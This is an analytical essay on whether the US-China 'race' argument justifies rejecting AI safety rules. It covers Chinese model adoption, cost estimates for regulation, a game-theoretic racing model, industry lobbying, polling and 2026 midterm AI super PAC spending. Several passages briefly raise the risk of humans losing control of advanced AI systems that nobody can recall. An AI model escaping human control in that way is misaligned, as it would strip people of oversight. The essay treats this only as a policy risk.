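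In late 2026 the best Chinese models were still some months behind the best American ones. In November the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked American models first, second and third overall (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). Public rankings may understate the American lead, because companies sometimes withhold their strongest models, as Anthropic did with Mythos, which it considered too dangerous for general release. Models that score within a few per cent of each other on a test can also differ greatly on long, difficult tasks.

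For Aschenbrenner, a gap of months could decide the race, but it hardly matters to a business that wants a cheap model to answer customers' questions. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American companies were adopting Chinese models with downloadable weights because they were cheap, easy to customise and worked well. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) lists Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as the chairs' examples. The chairs called the trend a security risk and wanted to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

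Their report is good evidence that China is competing for adoption, and doing well. It provides little evidence of a race to superintelligence, since a country that expected its best models to bring lasting dominance would be unlikely to let its companies give them away. Graylin says that Chinese officials at first rebuked Liang for releasing such a good model to everyone, but changed their minds when they saw the response abroad. Free models are also a limited victory, because an American company can run one on its own computers, pay nothing to its Chinese developer and replace it when something better appears.

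The evidence for a race for adoption is therefore much stronger than the evidence for a race for decisive advantage. China's government openly wants to lead the world in AI, and it is spreading the technology at home while Chinese companies win users abroad. The race to superintelligence is mainly between American companies, with a few Chinese ones following on smaller budgets. This judgment rests on public documents and visible spending, so it could be wrong if China has a secret programme, and Xi could change the policy quickly.

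### Could the frame create the race?

Rendall and colleagues warn that Chinese leaders may decide they can't accept coming second if they hear often enough that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the world. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the American plan came out. A Chinese participant there said the plan's opening line made it very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

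Chip controls may do more than rhetoric to create a race. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which each American restriction pushes China to seek leverage, possibly over Taiwan, where much of the world's advanced chipmaking takes place. Paul Triolo writes in the DigiChina forum that China's 2021 five-year plan treated chips and AI as part of ordinary modernisation, while the 2026 plan, the first since the controls, puts far more emphasis on self-reliance and breaking bottlenecks.

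The order of events fits the idea that American policy hardened China's, but doesn't prove it. China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, and its 2017 plan helped to start the American talk of a race. ChatGPT also appeared between the two five-year plans and would have pushed AI up any government's agenda. After several years of American warnings, China's main planning document still mentioned AGI in only one phrase.

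So far, the race framing has probably done more to speed up China's search for independence from American chips than to convince its leaders that superintelligence is worth pursuing above all else. That independence would make it easier for China to join a race later. The most likely trigger is evidence that AI can take over AI research, because Chinese leaders would then have a reason beyond American rhetoric to fear a lead of a few months. They would still have to interpret what American companies were doing, and an American government that had spent years promising "global dominance" would struggle to persuade them that its intentions were harmless.

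## The argument that a race rules out restraint

Suppose that America and China are racing, whether for customers or for superintelligence. It doesn't follow that Congress should reject a particular safety rule. To get from the race to a vote against the rule, an opponent needs five premises:

1. The lead matters greatly.
2. The rival will not slow down.
3. The proposed rule slows the leader.
4. The slowdown is large enough to lose the lead.
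5. Losing the lead is worse than the risk that the rule removes.

If all five premises hold, the rule does more harm than good. If any one fails, the race is no reason to oppose that rule, although it might be a reason to oppose a stricter one. Politicians who talk about beating China mostly defend the first two premises, but the case against a particular bill depends just as much on the other three.

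### What the lead is worth

In a May 2026 paper that compares two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argued that democracies have to stay ahead of authoritarian governments in AI because the leaders can shape the rules and norms for it. The company also thinks democracies can stay ahead, because they have far more computing power. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* reports that the paper cites an estimate putting Huawei's total computing capacity at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

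*Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of ChinAI, a newsletter on Chinese AI, compares Anthropic's confidence to religious dogma. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that America can't simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities the lead is in, how big it has to be and how long it has to last. He also asks how a small advantage in models would become military domination when factories, energy, engineers and alliances matter too. AI may also turn out to be only as important as electricity or cars. *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, points out that electricity made Edison rich but left the balance of power unchanged.

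America's lead may also be hard to keep. The law professor Gilad Abiri, in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, cites a popular ranking of chatbots in which the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The gap narrowed even though America had about ten times as much AI computing power and far more private investment.

Those who want to protect the lead can reply that past gaps are a poor guide to a future in which AI does most AI research. *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, a blog post that defends parts of the race argument, says that if AI becomes something like a god, "losing is forever". One reader disagreed in a comment, writing that a leader whose systems are a million times more capable may still be only a few months ahead, and that a rival that improves at a faster rate will overtake it. The leader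 would gain permanent dominance only if it used those months to stop everyone else, for instance by buying up the world's AI chips.

### Whether China would slow down

According to Graylin, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic said in an interview in the summer of 2026 that they would like to slow down but couldn't, because China wouldn't. Graylin calls this a misunderstanding, since China already checks AI models before release. Abiri reports that Baidu waited about six months for a security assessment of its chatbot, ERNIE Bot.

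But Abiri reports that most leading Chinese models passed the checks within weeks, and Graylin says that regulation hasn't slowed China much. So their evidence better supports the view that a country can regulate AI and keep up than the view that China would agree to fall behind. Much of the checking concerns what a model tells the public, which has little to do with how capable the model is.

*Contra Scott* defends the premise better, arguing that even if Chinese leaders don't believe in superintelligence today, the party has often redirected money quickly when it saw a strategic opportunity.

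The premise is also ambiguous. "China will not slow down" may mean that China won't slow down first, which is probably true, or that it would race whatever America did. Only the second meaning rules out an agreed slowdown, and nobody has tested it. Rendall and colleagues describe the situation as a security dilemma, in which each side's attempt to protect itself alarms the other. If they are right, some of China's speed is a response to America's.

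### What a safety rule costs

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Alexander, who favours safety rules, tried to put a number on the delay. He considered laws like California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which mostly require the largest developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test for catastrophic abilities and report dangerous results. His estimate has four steps:

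1. Two organisations that already run such tests, METR and Apollo Research, spend perhaps $5 million and $15 million a year. A large company pays higher salaries, so it might spend $25 million.
2. Alexander expected OpenAI's GPT-6 to cost $25–75 billion to train, so testing would add about 0.1% at most.
3. People who work at AI companies told him that most of the burden would come from complexity, staffing and delay, and suggested 1% in all.
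4. The rules that campaigners want next, such as outside audits and chips that report their location, might add another 1%.

He estimated that America had ten times as much computing power as China and thought this gave it a lead of one to two years. Adding 2% to costs would reduce the advantage to about 9.8 times. If every doubling of computing power adds the same amount of time to the lead, America's lead would shrink by three to six days.

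Alexander also considered that a rule might cost 10% and that ten such burdens might accumulate. He compared safety rules with a decision to sell China large numbers of advanced chips. The table applies the same conversion to each case.

| Change | America's advantage in computing power | Time lost |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that add 2% to training costs | 9.8 times | 3–6 days |
| A rule that adds 10% | 9.1 times | 15–30 days |
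| Ten rules that each add 10% | 3.9 times | 5–10 months |
| Large chip sales to China | About 2 times | 8–17 months |

The 1% figure comes from conversations with unnamed people, so it could easily be several times too high or too low. But the estimate for chip sales is so much larger that the comparison would still hold. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, likewise called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant factor within America's control. Alexander wrote before President Trump allowed H200 sales to China, so the tenfold advantage may be out of date.

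*Contra Scott* accepts most of the figures but objects that safety work also slows the rest of a company. It says Facebook's legal department has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, but slows the business by far more than that. It adds that rules tend to grow and may put off the young researchers whom AI companies want to hire. This is plausible, but the post doesn't measure these effects, and Alexander had already multiplied the direct cost by ten to allow for delay.

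A more serious difficulty is that some rules impose a wait that a company can't shorten by spending more. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. A 2% rise in training costs is equivalent to a delay of three to six days, so this wait would be at least ten times as long.

Abiri thinks good rules can speed companies up. British financial firms that tested products under the regulator's supervision won authorisation 40% faster than usual. After reforms that began in 1992, the American drug regulator's median review time fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9. But these figures compare a good approval process with a worse one, so they don't show that a drug reaches patients sooner than it would without approval. Abiri acknowledges that bad rules are expensive, and cites an estimate that the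 Dodd-Frank Act, the main American banking law after the 2008 crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year.

A safety rule could still help America's position in other ways. SB 53 makes developers report how they protect unreleased model weights, and Alexander argues that security against a rogue AI also keeps out Chinese spies. *Contra Scott* replies that companies already guard weights worth billions of dollars, and that theft doesn't seem to be driving Chinese progress. Neither gives evidence of how much SB 53 has changed companies' security.

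How much a rule affects the race also depends on what it covers. Alexander worries more about Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination, because it burdened the schools, hospitals and small businesses that use AI. He argues that China hopes to win by putting AI to use, so a law that discourages Americans from using it could matter more than one that makes a huge company run extra tests.

### What losing would mean

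A safety rule that loses America the lead could still be worth having if the risk it removes is bad enough. Opponents of restraint answer that a government like China's could use advanced AI to control its own people and dominate others, perhaps permanently. They add that a safety rule would remove only part of a danger that may never arise.

Rendall and colleagues reply that racing has dangers of its own. America might lose the race anyway. Governments might hand decisions about nuclear weapons to AI to save time in a crisis. Two countries could also go to war with each expecting to win, since nobody can count AI capabilities the way spies count missiles. Or humans could lose control of the AI, in which case it would hardly matter which country had built it. Bauschard similarly questions whether America would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh every other source of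 national strength.

Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that leaving AI unbuilt may hand it to authoritarian powers, "while building it too fast is reckless". A person can therefore care a great deal about the US lead and still want to give up some of it for safety.

### Abiri's critique and the best answer to it

Abiri calls giving up safety rules for speed the "Regulation Sacrifice". He says it makes sense only if a lead lasts, if rules cause serious delay, and if coming first improves security more than careless development harms it. He rejects all three assumptions and examines the last over three periods. In the first year, he argues, unregulated models help propagandists and hackers. Over the next few years, they could help far more people make biological weapons. After that, companies might release systems that nobody can control or recall.

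His central point is that AI spreads. Meta's LLaMA model, for example, leaked online in March 2023, and people soon built their own versions of it. If a democracy rushed to build AGI first so that it would have democratic values, an authoritarian government might be retraining a stolen copy a few months later.

But the speed at which AI spreads also weakens Abiri's case. An American rule can't keep a capability out of the world for long if a Chinese developer will soon have it and faces no such rule. America could end up facing the same danger without the lead. A small lead is also easier to lose, so Abiri's figures make a short delay look riskier even though they make the lead look less valuable. Alexander has the opposite problem. His figure of a tenfold American advantage makes a short delay look nearly harmless, but it also suggests that America has a lead worth protecting. A critic of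 the race argument can't rely on both sets of figures at once.

Abiri's partial reply is that some safeguards work no matter who builds the model. He mentions screening synthetic DNA orders, which could stop an attacker in America even if the instructions came from a Chinese chatbot. Slowing frontier development could also give people time to prepare defences. These are good reasons for particular rules, but they don't support his claim that the choice between regulation and security is a false one.

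### A model of racing

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, used a small mathematical model to study how competition affects safety. It works like this:

1. There are *n* teams. Each has a capability, *c*, which is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* builds the first AI, so a team can improve its chances by cutting precautions.
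4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.
5. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*. The letter *e* stands for enmity. At 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

A high μ means skill matters much more than cutting corners. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own.

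Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so the gain is ε*se*/μ. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* = μ/(*en*). The chance of disaster is then 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is at least as large as *en*.

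Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. These are the chances of disaster for a few values:

| Teams, enmity and μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
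| 2 teams, *e* = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Lower enmity between teams and a greater role for skill always make the race safer. More teams usually make it more dangerous, and, surprisingly, so does knowing everyone's capability. A leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut precautions, whereas teams without this information can't react to a close race. This is awkward for governments because they usually want to know how far along a rival is.

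Armstrong and colleagues didn't examine a law that binds only one team, but their assumptions are enough to calculate its effect. In the first row of the table, where neither team knows its own or its rival's capability, both teams choose a safety level of 0.5 if there is no law. If a law holds one team to complete safety and the rival carries on as before, the regulated team wins only one time in eight, and the chance of disaster falls only to 44%, which is roughly what opponents of restraint expect.

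But a rival that knows about the law has less need to take risks, and its best choice becomes a safety level of about 0.82. The regulated team then wins a third of the time, and the chance of disaster falls to 12%. That leaves the regulated team better off than before the law, when it built a successful AI only a quarter of the time. A real rival might not respond this way, and the model assumes that the first AI decides the whole outcome. Still, the model shows that regulating only one side doesn't always leave that side worse off, even when the two are bitter enemies.

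### Two payoff tables

In a simpler model, each country chooses between restraint and racing. The numbers in the next two tables are invented. The first number in each pair is America's payoff and the second is China's, and higher is better.

In a prisoner's dilemma, racing alone is the best outcome:

| | China restrains itself | China races |
|---|---|---|
| America restrains itself | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
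| America races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, America gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, America gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better either way, and the same is true for China. So both race and get 1, although both would have got 3 by holding back. A promise doesn't help, because each side gains by breaking it, so they need an agreement with penalties.

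Now suppose that a country that races alone has a fair chance of losing control of its own AI. Its payoff drops from 4 to 2, and the game becomes a stag hunt:

| | China restrains itself | China races |
|---|---|---|
| America restrains itself | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| America races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

America now does best by doing whatever China does. Mutual restraint is stable once both sides expect it, and so is mutual racing. With these numbers, America should restrain itself if it thinks China is more than 50% likely to do the same. Inspections and other ways to build trust can therefore change the outcome without any penalties.

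People who talk about a decisive advantage usually have the first table in mind, while Rendall and colleagues' warnings about losing control fit the second. Which table applies depends on how dangerous it is to win, and that is a question about AI safety as much as about China. Both tables describe slowdowns large enough to change who leads, so they barely apply to a rule that delays development by a few days.

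### A break-even sum

The last step in the argument compares two risks. A rule is worth having if the harm it prevents is greater than the harm of losing the lead multiplied by how much the rule raises the chance of losing it. The numbers below are invented to show how the comparison works.

Suppose an AI catastrophe would do 1,000 units of harm and a rule cuts its probability from 2% to 1.5%. The rule averts 5 units of expected harm. If losing the lead to China would do 400 units of harm, the rule breaks even when it adds 1.25 percentage points to the chance of losing (5 ÷ 400). Someone who thinks losing would be as bad as the catastrophe should accept an increase of only 0.5 percentage points.

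Suppose the rule delays America by three days, and China would otherwise finish on a random day in the year after America. The delay raises China's chance of winning by 3 in 365, or about 0.8 percentage points, so the rule passes. If China would instead finish on a random day in the three months after America, the same delay would add about 3.3 points and the rule would fail. In the one-year race, a 60-day wait would add about 16 points, so it would have to cut the chance of catastrophe by more than 6 points to be justified. That is possible for someone who puts the chance at 20% without the wait, but someone who puts it at 2% has only 2 points to cut.

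The calculation counts losing by a day as a total loss, which makes sense only if the first country to finish wins everything. If finishing second is worth nearly as much as finishing first, a country could lose little even from the 60-day wait.

### The same premises applied to social media

When the race argument is applied to a law that bans endless scrolling and autoplaying videos for users under 16, the first claim to fail is that the lead matters greatly. A popular video app has little military use and can't build its own successor.

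Whether China slows down also matters much less for social media regulation. An American social media law would apply to every app that American teenagers use, so TikTok would have to change as well as Instagram. American platforms could keep their usual feeds in other countries, where they compete with Chinese apps for users. But an American safety rule for training AI models can't easily bind a company that trains its models in China.

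The law would probably reduce the companies' revenue, since teenagers would see fewer advertisements. This leaves opponents with one version of the race argument, which is that a rule for Instagram or YouTube might slow AI work at Meta and Google, because both pay for AI research partly with advertising money. But that argument is about the lead in AI, and opponents would have to show that the lost revenue was large enough to matter to companies that each planned to spend well over $100 billion on capital projects in 2026.

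Finally, the law addresses harm that parents say their children are already suffering, while the losses it would cause are mostly commercial. Opponents can still argue that the ban wouldn't work or would violate the First Amendment, but neither objection depends on competition with China.

The race argument also applies poorly to some AI rules. If a state barred companion chatbots from flirting with children, every company serving those children would have to comply, and research into more capable models would not slow much. Anyone who argued that the rule would help China win the race would need to explain how.

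## What the race argument gives AI companies, and whom it persuades

The race argument can give AI companies leverage, meaning the ability to make a government worse off for refusing them, even if the argument is unsound. An official who fears being blamed for losing to China may drop a safety rule without asking how many days it would delay AI development. How much leverage the companies gain depends on how convincing officials, legislators and voters find the argument.

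### Sources of leverage

Platform companies had leverage because people used their services every day. In February 2021 Facebook blocked news in Australia for about a week over a bill that would have made it pay publishers, and the government amended the bill. Using this leverage backfired for TikTok in March 2024, when it urged its American users to phone Congress and so many did that some offices turned off their phones. A House committee approved the bill against TikTok the same day by 50 votes to 0, and several members took the calls as proof of the influence they feared.

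| Source of leverage | What a government risks by refusing | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms: users | Anger from voters who lose a service | Pressure from users can alarm legislators |
| Platforms: advertising | Harm to small businesses, and to politicians who advertise there | Advertisers can go elsewhere |
| Platforms: control of political speech | Less reach for politicians' own posts | Using it invites charges of censorship |
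| AI companies: defence contracts | Loss of tools that the armed forces rely on | The government can choose another supplier |
| AI companies: data-centre investment | Loss of construction work, growth and share prices | Many communities don't want data centres |
| AI companies: a claim to be indispensable to national power | Blame for losing to China | It works only on people who believe in the race |

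Defence companies used the China argument early. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as America on AI. Graylin estimates America's 2026 spending at more than ten times China's. Transformer reports that the Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Scale AI won a $249 million defence deal in 2022, and the software company Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion.

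Investment matters more to the White House. Rouhandeh (2026) writes in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* that the Trump administration has "bet its economic platform on the AI industry". Smith describes a $2.5 trillion sell-off of technology shares in the days after the November elections. Trump has tied his record to the AI boom, so he has good reason to fear another sell-off like that one.

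The claim that AI companies are indispensable in a race with China influences officials only if they believe it, so companies have a reason to keep repeating it. A data centre, by contrast, brings construction work to a district whether or not its senator believes in the race. An AI company that warns about China does have an advantage over a platform that makes threats, because it is only predicting what somebody else will do. To carry out its threat in Australia, Facebook had to cut off users' news itself and take the blame.

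### One rival, many requests

In March 2025 OpenAI sent the White House its suggestions for the AI Action Plan. By Transformer's count, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it into every policy proposal, including faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI and looser copyright restrictions on training data. Transformer is critical of the race argument, and its main funder has close links to OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, but anyone can check the count against OpenAI's submission.

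The race argument supports some of the requests better than others. Copyright rules could slow an American developer that had to negotiate with millions of authors while Chinese developers ignored copyright. A rule that only required payment would raise the developer's costs more than it would delay its work. Government use of AI has little to do with how fast OpenAI can train its next model, but it would help America in a race for adoption and bring OpenAI customers.

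The plan that followed in July took up the first two of these requests but not the one on copyright. This is weak evidence that OpenAI persuaded anyone, because President Trump had already appeared with Sam Altman in January to announce a huge data-centre project.

The campaign against California's SB 1047 in 2024 is a better test, since it had to persuade people who weren't already on the industry's side. The bill was the first American proposal to make companies test powerful models for safety before releasing them. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, paid for a website to tell Californians that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Responsible Statecraft points out that opponents also relied on ordinary economic arguments about innovation.

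California's legislature passed the bill anyway. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, but his veto message didn't mention China. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53. The warnings about China may have added to the pressure on Newsom, but his explanation gives no sign that they were decisive.

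### Belief and interest

Nvidia and Anthropic both want America to beat China, but Nvidia calls export controls "misguided" and Anthropic wants tighter ones. Each position suits the company's business. Nvidia loses sales when the government closes the Chinese market, while Anthropic competes with Chinese developers who need the chips. Like Nvidia, a trade group that represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft has resisted stronger controls.

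Who is right in this dispute depends on how quickly Chinese chipmakers could replace Nvidia's products and on whether a lead of a few months is worth much. An official can't settle those questions by deciding to be tougher on China, and each company has an incentive to give the answers that help it.

That doesn't make either of them insincere. One sign of sincerity is taking positions that go against one's own interests. Anthropic has funded a campaign for rules that would bind the company itself, and Dario Amodei wants a compulsory wait before much stronger models help to build their successors. These positions are better evidence of belief than Anthropic's support for chip controls, which do it little harm. A sceptic could still reply that a large company can afford to comply with rules that would hurt smaller competitors.

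Mark Zuckerberg's record suggests self-interest more than conviction. In 2016, while Facebook was courting the Chinese government, he jogged around Tiananmen Square. Two years later, he warned the Senate about Chinese companies. Facebook's fading hopes of entering China explain the change at least as well as a new fear of China does.

Other cases are harder to judge. After publishing *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres and now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. He gains if governments and investors accept his account of the race, but someone who didn't believe it probably wouldn't build a fund around it. Marc Andreessen, a founder of Andreessen Horowitz, called Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI" in an essay against safety regulation. His firm's investments would benefit from lighter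 rules, but he may well believe what he wrote.

### Six Senate hearings

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, looked for industry arguments in senators' own statements. The study covers six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with about 15 hours of testimony. Leach read the transcripts, picked out passages that were mostly about three lines long, and grouped them by theme.

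Company representatives repeated three ideas that senators took up: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop it, and American companies are building technology that serves the country's values and interests. Leach calls the third idea "AI nationalism". Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, asked senators to balance concerns about security and misuse against "preserving the U.S. lead". Senator Chris Coons worried that China was building the Communist Party's values into its AI, and wanted AI that would strengthen open markets and democracy.

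Coons was making a values argument, though, and someone who wants AI to support democracy might well want to regulate it. Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chairman, said a pause in development wasn't going to happen. But he compared AI to a gold rush, which implies that the reason was competition between companies rather than with China.

Leach is openly critical of the industry and gives examples of each theme rather than counts, so another researcher could have sorted the same passages differently. Leach also gives inconsistent figures for witnesses, saying that 21 people testified but that industry representatives made up "ten of sixteen participants". The witness list has 21 names, eight of them labelled simply as tech industry. It also puts Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus partly in that category, although both are academics who have called for stricter rules.

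A study of this kind can show that senators and executives talked alike, but not who persuaded whom. Coons could have distrusted the Chinese government long before he heard from any AI company. Blumenthal's conduct suggests that sharing the executives' language didn't determine which policies a senator supported. In September 2023, partway through the hearings, he and the Republican Josh Hawley proposed requiring companies to get a licence to develop the most powerful models.

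### What voters say

Many Americans want the United States to lead in AI. In June, Pew Research Center asked 3,488 adults how important it was for the country to lead the world in developing the technology (*What Americans think about the global AI race*, 2026). Of these, 43% said extremely or very important, 34% somewhat important, and 22% not too or not at all important. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say extremely or very important (54% against 34%), and people over 65 were more than twice as likely to say so as those under 30. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* similarly concludes that Americans care strongly about keeping an edge over China. It adds that DeepSeek's chatbot was the most downloaded app in the United States in early 2025.

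Those surveys measure how much people value the lead, but not what they would give up for it. The polling company Change Research asked about this trade-off. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that in the company's April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters, a majority preferred stricter rules for AI even if this meant potentially ceding America's lead to China. More Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it. In March 2025 the company had asked 2,299 voters about stricter rules that would make American companies less competitive globally, and a majority chose the rules then too. A majority in 2025 also wanted America to keep its lead and slow China down.

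Swartz doesn't give the percentages or the exact wording, so the size of the majorities is unclear. The word "potentially" may also have made the choice easier, since respondents who doubted that rules would lose America the race could pick them without seeming to give anything up. And many respondents may not have believed America was ahead. In Pew Research Center's survey, 36% thought China was ahead in AI and 12% thought America was.

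Other surveys address the question less directly. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, commissioned a poll of 1,007 likely voters in June 2026. Its report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), found that 78% chose mandatory safety standards and 8% chose no regulation, with Republicans supporting standards nearly as much as Democrats. The wording favored the standards, because the alternative left users responsible for anything illegal and did not mention the risk of losing to China. But 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats supported export controls to keep AI from adversaries. Voters who want both export controls and safety standards at home are closer to the threat frame than to the race frame.

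*The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports a survey of almost 6,200 people for the Institute for Family Studies, which opposes federal preemption of state AI laws. Respondents saw quotations without their authors' names. In one, David Sacks said that America should "do everything we can to help our companies win" and cut red tape; 35% agreed and 21% disagreed. Toscano and Stone present this as a sign of scepticism, but more respondents agreed than disagreed. A larger share, 60%, supported Pope Leo XIV's call for AI builders to "cultivate moral discernment".

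They also ran an experiment in which each person considered one candidate with a randomly chosen party and position on AI. Candidates who wanted to make companies liable for harm to children gained support from both parties' voters. Republicans nationally were fairly neutral about candidates who wanted to limit state AI laws, but Republicans in Michigan and Louisiana strongly opposed those candidates. None of the positions mentioned China, so the experiment shows how voters respond to candidates before anyone makes the race argument.

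Support for safety extends beyond the United States. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between policies whose features vary at random so that researchers can estimate how much each feature matters. Respondents in all seven countries studied, including China and the United States, preferred safety to innovation on average. But giving up some innovation is a smaller sacrifice than giving up a lead over a rival. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones 2026) reports a comparison closer to the race argument, although respondents rated guardrails and American leadership separately, and the sponsor was a coalition of artists and writers with a stake in copyright rules.

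A stronger test would give half the respondents a warning about China and then ask everyone about the same rule. GovAI's 2019 *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes an early experiment with messages about an arms race and concludes that warning people about the dangers of such a race also requires explaining the policy trade-offs. Polls from 2025 and 2026 suggest that most voters want safety rules when they hear about a trade-off with China, but nobody has shown how well that preference would survive a long advertising campaign.

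### Money in the 2026 midterms

The midterms brought the largest such campaign so far. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). Super PACs are committees that can spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The main opponents were two networks, each with one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans.

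Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national standard. According to Transformer, it promised to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Andreessen and his co-founder Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave another $25 million. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that the network said it had raised more than $140 million by April 2026.

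The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave $20 million to a related non-profit in February 2026, saying it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines". *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the non-profit from spending the money on elections, though Amodei personally gave Public First $1 million. The networks disagree less than their spending suggests, since both accept some guardrails and differ mainly over whether a federal standard should replace state laws.

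The committees seldom argued about AI in front of voters. Most of their advertisements in Texas avoided the subject, presumably because polls showed that voters distrusted it. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes a Leading the Future advertisement that praised Chris Gober, a Republican House candidate, for supporting technology investment to "defeat China" but never mentioned AI. Candidates on the other side also invoked China. Colin Allred, a Democrat supported by Public First, wanted to win the AI race through export controls on chips while leaving state AI laws in place.

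Sledge counts $50.7 million of spending by the two networks in the primaries, including $21.3 million on Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act who was running for a House seat in Manhattan. Sataua's figures for the two sides add up to slightly more. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the district hardly voted against regulation.

| Contest | Network and position | Spending | Result |
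|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future, against Bores | More than $8.1 million | Bores lost |
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Public First, for Bores | About $15 million | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Committees linked to Leading the Future, for Darline Graham (Republican) | $4.1–4.8 million, depending on the count | Graham lost |
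| Montana 1st District | Leading the Future, for Aaron Flint (Republican) | $590,000 | Flint conceded |
| Florida 25th District | Leading the Future, for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat) | $260,000 | Moskowitz won |
| Florida 25th District | Public First, for Scott Singer (Republican) | $857,000 | Singer lost |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First, against Gabe Evans (Republican) | $600,000 | Evans lost |
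| Nebraska, Senate | Public First, for Pete Ricketts (Republican) | $274,000 | Ricketts won |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First, for Rhett Marques (Republican), in the primary | $960,000 | Marques lost the general election |

The figures come from Sataua and from White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*. Democrats won five of the six general elections in the table, whichever network backed them, so the swing against Republicans explains the results better than AI money does. Axios had already concluded in July, in *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), that candidates weren't clearly winning or losing on AI alone.

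The South Carolina election came closest to being about the AI industry. The Democrat, Annie Andrews, attacked her opponent over the industry's spending and called her "Data Center Darline". On the same night, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). A warning about China does little to address voters' worries about the water supply or their electricity bills.

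Leading the Future grew cautious after the primaries. It spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats, and had just over $20 million left at the end. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Even so, a large fund can influence legislators without winning elections. Ian Vandewalker, a campaign finance expert, told The Texas Tribune that legislators may be afraid to anger an industry that will probably spend again. That fear should be weaker after the losses. White makes the same argument about the cryptocurrency committees, which spent $64 million but failed to keep Sherrod Brown out of the Senate.

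### Officials, legislators and voters

Executive officials are the most receptive to the race argument. The China specialist Samm Sacks told Transformer, "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". According to Responsible Statecraft, Andreessen has said that policymakers who favour regulating AI start talking about the need to beat China once he raises the subject. Both may exaggerate, since Andreessen is describing his own persuasiveness and Sacks is a critic of the rivalry. But President Biden's chip controls support their accounts, since only a few officials had to agree on a far-reaching policy.

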